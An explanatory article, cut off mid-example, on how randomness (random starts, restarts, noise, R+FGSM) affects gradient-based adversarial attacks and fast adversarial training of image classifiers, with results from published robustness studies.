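# Randomness in adversarial attacks on defended image classifiers

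## What is an adversarial attack, and where can randomness enter it?

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a search for a small change to an image that makes the classifier mislabel it. The classifiers are mostly deep neural networks, functions that take an image's pixel values and return a score for each possible label. In 2013 and 2014 researchers found that changes too faint for a person to notice could give a wrong label the highest score. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bagel photograph that a network labels as a piano after such a change. Logistic regression and tree-based models have the same weakness.

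Defences soon followed, then attacks on those defences, and many of both use random numbers. Some attacks break a defence because of their randomness, but in other cases a deterministic attack would have worked as well. The difference depends on how the attack searches and how the defence affects that search, so the mechanics come first.

### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example for an image x with correct label y as an image x′ that is close to x under some measure of distance but that the classifier labels incorrectly. The usual measure is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. The limit on that change is the perturbation budget, ε. All images within ε of x form the ε-ball, which is a box under the ℓ∞ norm because each pixel value can move up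 or down by as much as ε independently of the others. Some work instead uses the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change.

In *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended models, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set the budgets that most later work uses. They are 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values (32 × 32 pixels with three values each), and an attacker may change each by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Real attackers face no such limit, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call this threat model "highly limited" in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They still defend it because it makes robustness measurable, and because a model that fails under small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

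An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label. Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs, either the scores (the soft-label setting) or just the winning label (the hard-label setting). Some black-box attackers see no outputs and use a transfer attack, in which they compute the adversarial example on a model of their own, the surrogate, in the hope that it also fools the target.

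Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size, and the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so researchers run an attack and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. If 600 of 1,000 images remain correctly labeled, the reported figure is 60%, but a better attack might fool another 100 and lower it to 50%. Every reported robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and it depends on the attack as well as the model.

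The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, which means training the classifier on adversarial examples generated along the way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two layers:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the model's weights, L for the loss (a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse), S for the set of permitted changes and E for the average over the training data. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. Their CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried in 2017. A year later, Athalye and colleagues measured its accuracy at 47%, in a study where they reduced the accuracy of most of the other defences they examined to nearly zero.

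### FGSM and PGD

Most white-box attacks rest on the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written ∇L: for every pixel value, how fast the loss rises if that value goes up a little. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the simplest way to use it, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(θ, x, y))

The attack changes each pixel value once, by the full budget ε, raising it where the gradient is positive and lowering it where the gradient is negative. With a large ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, this single step made an undefended network mislabel 89.4% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST test set.

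Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves any value outside the permitted box back to its edge. PGD with a single step of size ε from the original image is the same as FGSM. The following invented example shows one step partway through a run, using four pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255, with ε = 8 and α = 2.

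| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 120 | 64 | 200 | 3 |
| Current value | 125 | 71 | 193 | 1 |
| Gradient | +0.03 | +0.0004 | −0.01 | −0.2 |
| After the step | 127 | 73 | 191 | −1 |
| Permitted range | 112–128 | 56–72 | 192–208 | 0–11 |
| After projection | 127 | 72 | 192 | 0 |

Value A takes the full step. B and C overshoot by one and are moved back to the edge of the box, and D stops at 0 because no pixel can be darker than black. The gradient at D is 500 times as large as the one at B, but the step is 2 for both because the sign operation discards size. This makes sense in a box because, if the loss is close to linear, each value contributes its gradient times its change, and the total is largest when every value moves as far as it can in its favourable direction. A value whose gradient is exactly zero does not move, and some defences make the gradient zero across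 the entire image.

### Gradient masking

A model exhibits gradient masking when adversarial examples exist but its gradients do not lead an attack to them. Carlini and colleagues stress that the attack fails even though the set of adversarial examples has not shrunk. Athalye and colleagues trace gradient masking to three sources.

One way a defence can hinder a gradient-based attack such as PGD is by making the gradient missing or wrong. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels before classification, the output changes in jumps and is flat between them. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction in which to change the image. Numerical instability can unintentionally have a similar effect. Athalye and colleagues got around such defences by keeping the rounding step when they ran the classifier and replacing it with a smooth function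 only when they computed the gradient.

The defence can also introduce randomness. If the model randomly shifts or resizes the image before classifying it, a gradient from one call reflects only the transformation drawn for that call and may be misleading for the next. Attackers respond by averaging gradients over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

Gradients can also vanish or explode, which leaves them not much use to an attacker. This happens in defences that apply a network repeatedly to its own output, for instance to clean the image before classification. The chain rule multiplies one factor per round, so a hundred factors of 0.9 give about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 give nearly 14,000.

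Gradient masking was common in defences published in 2018. Athalye and colleagues examined nine that had appeared at one leading conference and found masking in seven. They broke six of those completely and the seventh in part. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey and testing tool, lists gradient masking as "still evolving" and records two newer forms. Diffusion-based purification, which uses an image-generating model to remove noise from the picture before classification, can return incorrect gradients. TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, can produce masking under certain training settings, even though its design includes no masking component.

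### Where an attacker can use randomness

An attacker can introduce randomness at several points in PGD. The search can start at a random point in the box instead of at the original image. The attacker can also repeat the search from other random starts and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues did this up to 100,000 times for a single image. Within a run, the attacker can add random noise to the gradient step or randomly vary the step size.

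An attacker who has no gradient, or doesn't trust it, can choose the search direction at random. SPSA nudges all pixel values up or down at random, measures how the loss changes, and averages several trials to estimate the gradient. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares SPSA, mostly with 16 samples per estimate, with PGD, which uses the actual gradient. As expected, SPSA was the weaker attack on nearly every model. The exception was one classifier with a Laplace kernel, where the comparison indicated gradient masking.

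The attacker can also use randomness in two ways around the gradient computation. The attacker may randomly resize or shift the image, so that the perturbation depends less on the quirks of one surrogate model. If the defence is randomised, the attacker may also run it repeatedly and average the results.

This last case involves two sets of random numbers. The attacker can see its own draws and discard the bad ones, so 99 failed restarts use up only computing time. The defender draws after the image has arrived, so the attacker cannot reject an unlucky draw and needs an adversarial example that works on most of the draws the defence might make. The attacker can therefore maximise over its own randomness but can only average over the defender's.

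Carlini and colleagues let the defender keep fresh random numbers secret, like a cryptographic key, provided the attacker knows the distribution they come from. They do not accept a single random vector that the defender fixes once and adds to every output, because an attacker could work it out by comparing observed outputs with expected ones. With a randomised defence, the same image may receive the right label on one call and a wrong one on the next, so robust accuracy needs a new definition. RobustBench excludes such models partly for that reason.

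### Why noise alone is weak

Adding random noise without using the gradient rarely works as an attack, and a short calculation shows why. Let g be the gradient of the loss at x, and suppose the loss is roughly linear within the box. A change δ then raises the loss by about g · δ, the sum over all pixel values of gradient times change.

If every value moves by exactly ε in the direction of its gradient, every term in the sum is positive and the gain is ε times the sum of the absolute gradients, written ε‖g‖₁. If each value still moves by ε but a coin toss decides its direction, the expected gain is zero. The variances of the terms add up to ε² times the sum of the squared gradients, so the typical gain or loss is one standard deviation, ε‖g‖₂. The gain from the aligned step is therefore larger than that from a typical random step by a factor of ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂. For a CIFAR-10 image whose 3,072 gradient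 entries are all equally large, that ratio is √3,072, or about 55. Noise drawn uniformly from the range between −ε and ε, which is more common, is weaker still and raises the ratio to 96.

Trying more random perturbations helps very little. The best of a million coin-toss perturbations would typically have an effect just under five standard deviations above zero, about 9% of the effect achieved with a single gradient computation. Carlini and colleagues make a related point about testing in general. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

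Equal gradient entries are the best case for the aligned step. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, proved that, up to constants, the same ratio determines how much larger random noise must be than the smallest adversarial change. Their result holds for linear classifiers and for others whose decision boundary is nearly flat close to the image. For a gradient pointing in a random direction, the ratio is about 0.8√d, where d is the number of pixel values, or 44 on CIFAR-10. If only one pixel value matters to the classifier, the ratio is 1 and noise works as well as the aligned step. The ratio is probably somewhat lower for defended models than for undefended ones. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that the gradients of robust classifiers cluster much more tightly around zero, which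 suggests that these models effectively ignore many pixels. If the weight were spread evenly over 300 of the 3,072 values, the ratio would fall from 55 to 17.

The advantage should also grow with image size, and experiments support at least the direction of this prediction. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), the mean squared change that an untargeted attack needed on one dataset fell about fifteenfold as the resolution rose from 64 to 400. It is still unclear whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of image data or the networks themselves.

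Measurements on real networks support the calculation. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) tested CIFAR-10 classifiers with both kinds of change in the same box, ε = 8/255. For the noise, they averaged accuracy over 100 uniform samples per image.

| Model | Clean images | Random noise | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.38% | 91.31% | 1.25% |
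| Adversarial training with PGD | 84.38% | 84.15% | 47.07% |

Noise lowered the standard model's accuracy by three percentage points, and PGD lowered it by 93. The average slightly understates the effect of noise, since a real attacker would keep the worst draw. But 79.17% of the images kept their correct label on at least 99% of the draws, so even an attacker who tried many draws would be far less successful than one using PGD.

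Newer results are similar. In *PRBench* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that a standard CIFAR-10 network kept 97.64% of its initially correct labels under uniform noise of radius 0.03, and 47.07% even at radius 0.12. Its accuracy was zero under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks with fixed settings. Training on noise does not close this gap. Their noise-trained network kept 99.12% of its initially correct labels at radius 0.03, but its accuracy was only 0.05% against PGD with 20 steps. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly found in 2014 that MNIST networks trained with random noise still mislabelled between 86% and 90% of FGSM examples.

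An attacker can leave most of the choice of direction to chance and still find small adversarial changes, as long as they search for the best combination of the random directions. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) measured the Euclidean distance an image must move before its label changes. Along a single random direction, this distance is about √d times the shortest adversarial change, where d is the number of pixel values, provided the decision boundary is not too curved. For ImageNet pictures, that factor is roughly 400. Searching for the best combination of m random directions reduces the factor to √(d/m), which is 10 when there is one direction for every hundred pixel values. On 1,000 images per network, the measured distances were on average within 4% of this prediction for a large ImageNet network and within 10% for a small CIFAR-10 one.

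This comparison holds only if the attacker has the right gradient. On a model with gradient masking, the computed g may be zero, so the "aligned" step does not change the image, or it may point in a direction that lowers the loss. The 55-fold advantage then disappears, and a random start or a random search direction becomes much more competitive with following the computed gradient.

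## Why can one random step make a single-step attack stronger?

If a model's gradient is misleading only very close to the image, an attacker can move a short distance away before computing it. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, built an attack called R+FGSM on this idea. It moves every pixel value up or down at random by an amount α, computes the gradient at the new point x′, and spends the rest of the budget on an ordinary FGSM step:

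x′ = x + α · sign(N(0, I))

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(θ, x′, y))

N(0, I) is an independent draw from a normal distribution for each pixel value. Only the sign of each draw matters, so the random step moves each pixel value up or down by α with equal probability. Since α is smaller than ε, the two steps together never exceed the budget. The paper's ImageNet experiment uses α = ε/2, so the two steps either add up to ε or cancel out at each pixel value. R+FGSM needs one gradient computation, the same as FGSM.

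### How training can bend the loss near the data

Adversarial training with PGD is slow because every batch of images needs many gradient computations. Single-step adversarial training uses one FGSM step instead, so it minimises the loss at the FGSM point:

min over θ of E [ L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ]

x_FGSM depends on the model's gradient, and therefore on the weights θ that training adjusts. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the loss in this formula can be low for two reasons. The model may be robust, with no high-loss points in the box, or the loss may curve so sharply around the training images that FGSM steps in the wrong direction and misses the high-loss points that remain. They call the second solution a degenerate global minimum. Both solutions give the same low loss, so minimizing it doesn't favour the robust model.

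An Inception v3 network, an ImageNet classifier that earlier researchers had adversarially trained on single-step examples, showed signs of the degenerate solution. On 1,000 test images, a single-step attack on the standard network reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached. On the adversarially trained network, it reached only 7%. The cosine similarity between the single-step and iterative perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradient's average norm rose from 0.10 to 0.17 after adversarial training, so the attack weakened because the gradient pointed in a poor direction for increasing the loss, not because it had vanished.

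Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network were also weaker against other networks. Those computed on the adversarially trained Inception v3 made an undefended Inception v4 mislabel 31.1% of images, compared with 39.2% for those computed on the standard Inception v3. If training had only made the network better at withstanding strong perturbations, the ones computed on it should still have fooled other networks about as often.

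### The ImageNet experiment

Tramèr and colleagues tested the random step on 10,000 ImageNet images, with ε = 16/256 and α = ε/2. This ε is about four times the budget that RobustBench later set for ImageNet. They compared three attacks: a variant of FGSM that moves the image towards the label the model considers least likely, the same attack after a random half-step, and a two-step attack that computes a gradient for each half-step. The table gives the share of images mislabelled.

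| Network | One gradient step | Random step, then gradient step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 60.2% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The adversarially trained Inception v3 mislabels 22.0% of unchanged images, and the ordinary single-step attack barely raised that error rate. Adding a random step raised it to 64.8% without an extra gradient computation. On the other networks, the random step increased the attack's error rate by 6 to 16 percentage points. Even for undefended networks, then, the gradient at the original image was less useful to the attack than the gradient a random half-step away.

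The attacks in the last two columns both finish with a gradient half-step, so they differ only in the direction of the first half-step. On the adversarially trained Inception v3, a random first half-step worked better than one that followed the gradient, which is strong evidence of gradient masking. On the other four networks, the gradient worked better. These include the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, whose gradient at the image was poor but still better than a random direction. An attacker who can compute a second gradient would usually do better with that than with a random step.

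A further experiment supports the diagnosis. The team trained new networks partly on adversarial examples from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the training could not change. The two-step attack was again stronger than the random one on these new networks. The random step also made the examples less likely to fool other models, which is a drawback outside the white-box setting.

### What the random step costs

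On a linear loss, random noise does not raise the loss on average, so the expected increase from R+FGSM is (ε − α)‖g‖₁, compared with ε‖g‖₁ for FGSM. With α = ε/2, the expected gain is half that of FGSM, and even a lucky random step adds far too little to make up the difference.

An invented example with a single pixel value shows when the random step helps despite this drawback. The budget is 8 and α is 4. In the straight case, the loss rises by 1 for every unit the pixel moves up. The kinked case is the same, except that the slope is reversed within one unit of the original value.

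| Change in loss | FGSM | R+FGSM | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight loss | +8 | +8 or 0, average +4 | +8 |
| Kinked loss | −6 | +6 or 0, average +3 | 0 |

On the kinked loss, the slope at the starting point is reversed, so FGSM takes its full step in the direction that lowers the loss. The two-step attack also begins in the wrong direction, but its second step returns it to where it started. The random step in R+FGSM leaves the kink whichever direction it takes, so the gradient step that follows can use the true slope to move upward. R+FGSM is therefore the strongest of the three attacks and FGSM the weakest, the same order as on the adversarially trained Inception v3. On the straight loss, R+FGSM is the weakest.

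The random step therefore helps only where a misleading gradient at the image would weaken the attack more than losing half of the budget does. Its gains on undefended ImageNet networks suggest that their loss was far from linear over a budget as large as 16/256. With a smaller budget, the linear approximation is usually better, so the advantage should shrink or reverse.

### Random starts in fast adversarial training

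If a random step makes a single-step attack stronger, training on that attack might produce a more robust model. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST and got a model with over 90% accuracy on R+FGSM examples but only 18.0% against PGD with 20 steps. Three years later, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found a version that worked much better. For each training image they

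1. draw a starting point uniformly from the whole box,
2. compute the gradient there and take one sign step of size α,
3. clip the result back to the box, and
4. update the weights on that image.

Unlike R+FGSM, this lets the random step use the full budget, and the gradient step can be larger than ε because clipping follows it. The results on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, against PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, depended heavily on the details:

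| Starting point in training | Step size α | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 0.00% |
| Perturbation left over from the previous batch | 8/255 | 42.37% |
| Random | 8/255 | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 0.00% |

Training took about 12 minutes. PGD training with seven steps and the same engineering shortcuts took 69 minutes and reached 50.69%, so the faster method produced a somewhat less robust model. A leftover perturbation worked nearly as well as a random one, an early hint that fresh random numbers might not be essential.

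Wong and colleagues also compared their method, a uniform random start followed by a full step, with R+FGSM training on MNIST (ε = 0.3, ten runs each). Their method averaged 86.21% robust accuracy, with a standard deviation below one point. R+FGSM averaged 34.58%, with a standard deviation of 36 points, which suggests that some runs went fairly well and others failed completely.

### Catastrophic overfitting

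The two rows at 0.00% show what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. A model trained on single-step examples gains robustness for a while, then loses nearly all of it within one or two epochs (passes through the training data), while its accuracy on the training attack rises sharply. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded one such collapse in FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, and accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in its box fell from 0.95 to 0.05. This looks like the degenerate minimum of 2017, reached suddenly partway through training.

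Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 100 batches to track the collapse. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unchanged images rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from a running average, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. Along this line, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but robustness fell by 69% to 77%. The training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back towards the robust ones, which is broadly consistent with the 2017 argument about two equally good minima.

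### What does the random start contribute?

Wong and colleagues attributed their success to more diverse perturbations. FGSM from the original image changes each pixel value by exactly ε (or not at all, if its gradient is zero), so a network can become robust only to changes of those sizes. A uniform random start adds the sizes in between. They supported this explanation by showing that PGD attacks on collapsed models settled on more intermediate pixel changes than attacks on healthy models did.

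Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by removing the diversity from PGD training. They pushed every pixel change to either −ε or +ε before each weight update, and robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. They proposed that the random start helps because it shortens the perturbation, which keeps the attack in a region where the loss is closer to linear. For a uniform start followed by a step α and clipping, they derived the root-mean-square Euclidean length

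√d · √( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) )

where d is the number of pixel values. At the recommended α = 1.25ε this is about 0.89ε√d, compared with ε√d for FGSM. With ε = 8/255, the same length comes from plain FGSM with a step of about 7/255. They trained a model that way, without any randomness, and it reached 45.35%. The random start gave 45.60% and full-length FGSM 36.35%, all with early stopping. They also found that the random start only postpones the collapse: it raised the largest workable ε from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero.

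The failed run with α = 16/255 doesn't separate the effects of diversity and length, because a step of 2ε changes both. It moves every pixel to the edge of the box wherever it started, which removes the diversity and restores the full length.

*Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) provides a better test of the length explanation. Its method, N-FGSM, draws noise from a box twice as wide as the budget, adds a full FGSM step and does not clip. If the noise and the gradient signs are independent, its perturbations are about 1.5 times as long as FGSM's, so under the length explanation it should collapse sooner. Instead, it stayed robust at large budgets where FGSM and the clipped random start both failed. De Jorge and colleagues treat the noise as data augmentation, a change made to the training image before the attack, and found that the trained model's loss surface was much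 less distorted. A shorter perturbation can evidently prevent a collapse at moderate budgets, but it isn't the only thing that can.

Training can also avoid catastrophic overfitting without added noise. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) link this collapse to gradients that concentrate on a few pixels while the sign step still moves every pixel by ε. They measure concentration by (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)², the square of the ratio that separates gradient steps from random noise. When this value is low, their method moves pixels with small gradients less. On ImageNet with ε = 6/255, it kept 19.79% accuracy under PGD, compared with 17.12% for N-FGSM, 16.49% for FGSM with a random start and 0.08% for plain FGSM. The last two figures call for some caution because, in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's ImageNet experiment at the same budget, the model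 with the random start collapsed after three epochs and plain FGSM did not.

*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) revives the diversity explanation in a different form. In a collapsed model trained with ε = 8/255, accuracy under FGSM dropped sharply at a step of 2/255 but was high again at 6/255. They attribute this to the fixed size and direction of the training step. Their method draws a random step size for each pixel, up to a limit that depends on how curved the loss is, and it avoided collapse in all their experiments. The 2020 test with PGD does not rule this explanation out, because PGD computes its perturbation over ten gradient steps and variety may matter more when there is only one.

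What no longer looks tenable is the hope that a random start is enough by itself. Pan combined a coin-toss start of size ε/2, as in R+FGSM, with two penalties on the difference between the model's outputs for clean and perturbed images, and half of the CIFAR-10 runs still collapsed. Resetting the weights to their running average whenever validation robustness dropped prevented this, and the final models reached 50.45% under AutoAttack. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained over twenty methods with the same network and settings, three runs each. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results:

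| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 33 min |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 32 min |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 94 min |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 43 min |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 117 min |

GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, penalizes gradients that change direction within the box, and LIET is a single-step method from 2025. Plain FGSM scores above zero here because Pan and Yao keep the checkpoint with the best validation robustness, which usually predates the collapse. The random start adds almost six points on average, but its results vary far more between runs than those of any other method in the table. Stronger noise without clipping adds another five points for the same compute, and its results vary much less between runs.

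A collapsed model can also appear robust to attacks that take more than one step. In Pan's experiment, the model's robust accuracy rose to 86% against PGD with three steps of 2/255, while PGD with ten steps was breaking it.

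## When do random starts and restarts strengthen an iterative attack?

A single-step attack computes one gradient, so one misleading gradient ruins it. PGD computes a new gradient after every step and can recover from a bad start, so the benefit of starting at a random point, or of repeating the run from another one, is less obvious. The benefit depends on how much a run's starting point affects its end point.

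In 2017, Mądry and colleagues started PGD at 100,000 random points in the box around each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images, and ran each attack until the loss stopped rising. They tested both standard and adversarially trained networks. For each image and network, the final losses formed a narrow cluster without extreme outliers.

The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the box, and the angles between their end points were close to 90 degrees. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. The box seems to contain a great many separate peaks of nearly equal height, so it hardly matters which one a run reaches.

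Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find significantly better peaks than PGD does. A network that withstands PGD should then withstand every such "first-order" attack. They compared this to cryptography, where a cipher has to resist only attackers with realistic computing power.

The experiment does not rule out isolated peaks with a much higher loss. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue only that gradient methods would have trouble finding them. An attack that doesn't follow gradients might find them more easily.

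Agreement between PGD runs from different random starts is not evidence of robustness if all the runs follow the same misleading gradients. This may have happened with the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained. When they limited the Euclidean length of the change instead of the largest pixel change, PGD could not find adversarial examples even at a length of 4.5, which is enough to alter what digit a person sees. An attack that used only the network's final labels showed that the network was much more fragile. The researchers suspected that filters in the first layer, which had learned to threshold the pixel values, were masking the gradient.

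Restarts can help even when all the runs end with similar losses, because an image counts as misclassified once its loss crosses a threshold. If the final losses fall on both sides of that threshold, some runs succeed and others narrowly fail. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, a single 40-step PGD run reduced accuracy to 93.2%, and 20 runs reduced it to 90.4%. With 100 steps, a single run reduced accuracy to 91.8%, and 20 runs reduced it to 89.3%.

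### Logit pairing

The starting point mattered far more for some networks developed the next year. In 2018 Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed three training penalties based on logits, the raw scores a network gives to labels before converting them into probabilities. Adversarial logit pairing penalises differences between the logits for an image and those for an adversarial version of it. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits for pairs of different, unchanged images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. The last two need no adversarial examples during training, so they take much less computation than adversarial training.

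Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested all three on 1,000 images per dataset. They first searched for the best step size and number of steps, then added restarts at those settings. This separates the effect of tuning from the effect of restarts.

| | PGD settings | Budget (of 255) | Default | Tuned | Runs in the last test |
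|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | untargeted | 76.5 | 40 steps of 2.55 | 200 steps of 50 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | untargeted | 16 | 10 steps of 2 | 400 steps of 4 | 100 |
| Tiny ImageNet | targeted | 16 | 10 steps of 2 | 400 steps of 4 | 100 |

Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels. The robust accuracies were as follows:

| Dataset and training method | Default, one run | Tuned, one run | Tuned, many runs |
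|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial logit pairing | 23.6% | 11.7% | 10.7% |
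| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, clean logit pairing | 12.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, logit squeezing | 12.8% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing (released model) | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

On MNIST with logit squeezing, tuning the attack lowered robust accuracy by 31.6 points, and adding restarts lowered it by another 34.0. The same changes lowered the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy by 2.5 and 4.7 points. The attack with restarts used up to two million gradient computations per image, compared with 40 at the default settings.

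Tuning helps partly because larger steps let the attack cross the whole box. Forty steps of 2.55 add up to 102, but the MNIST box is 153 wide, so a pixel value that starts near one edge cannot reach the other. Larger steps can also jump over small bumps in the loss. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found many local peaks for the networks with logit penalties.

On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, tuning the attack caused most of the drop in accuracy. Restarts added a few points at most, except on the released model, where they added 6.4. This doesn't show that restarts matter less on colour photographs, because Mosbach and colleagues used 100 runs there and 10,000 on MNIST. The share attributed to each also depends on the order, since tuning came first. They did not report restarts at the default settings, which might have succeeded on some of the images attributed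 to tuning.

The default settings could even rank the networks in the wrong order. On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing appeared more robust than adversarial training, with 27.0% accuracy against 16.0%. With tuned settings the two were almost level, and after 100 runs adversarial training was ahead by five points. The default settings also looked weak on MNIST. One run of SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs, reduced logit squeezing's accuracy to 54.1%, lower than default PGD did with the true gradients.

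Adversarial logit pairing kept about as much accuracy as adversarial training on MNIST and somewhat more on CIFAR-10, even after all the restarts. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether this was real robustness or another distortion of the loss surface. On Tiny ImageNet, adding logit pairing to adversarial training raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 points and lowered accuracy on unchanged images by 4.2 points.

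*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) separately tested the defence on full ImageNet and needed no restarts to break it. The attack targeted a model released by the defence's inventors, Kannan and colleagues, who had claimed 27.9% accuracy against targeted attacks with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 in Kannan and colleagues' own evaluation code already lowered accuracy substantially. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced its chosen label for 98.6% of images. The inventors acknowledged the result but replied that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released.

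Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss and sometimes found a bumpier surface, with lower loss close to the image. PGD took longer to climb it than on an undefended network, but it succeeded. An attack that fails on a bumpy surface may therefore need more steps rather than restarts.

### The chance of success per run

A short formula helps to separate these cases. Suppose that one PGD run from a random start fools the network on a particular image with probability p. If the starts are independent, all r runs fail with probability (1 − p)ʳ, so at least one succeeds with probability

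1 − (1 − p)ʳ

| Success per run (p) | 10 runs | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 63.2% | 99.995% |
| 0.00001 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If each run on an image succeeds with probability p = 0.001, ten runs have about a 1% chance of success, and 10,000 are nearly certain to succeed. An attacker needs about 3/p runs for a 95% chance of success, or 3,000 in this case. By the same rule, if 10,000 runs all fail, the attacker can be 95% confident only that p is below about 0.0003.

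Restarts increase r, while tuning the step size or the number of steps changes p. An invented example shows both effects. Suppose an attack can change one pixel value by up to 8 in either direction. The loss has a small, rounded peak at the original value, falls to its lowest points at −3 and +3, then rises to a moderate height at −8 and a greater one at +8, which is the only change that fools the network.

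- If PGD starts at the original value, the gradient is zero and the value never moves.
- With a random start and steps of 1, any run that begins between −3 and +3 returns to the small peak. Runs that begin below −3 end at −8, and those that begin above +3 succeed. That is 5/16 of all starts, so p is 0.31 and five runs have an 85% chance of success.
- With steps of 6, a run that begins between −3 and 0 jumps over the small peak, lands beyond +3 and continues to +8. This raises p to 0.5, and five runs now have a 97% chance.

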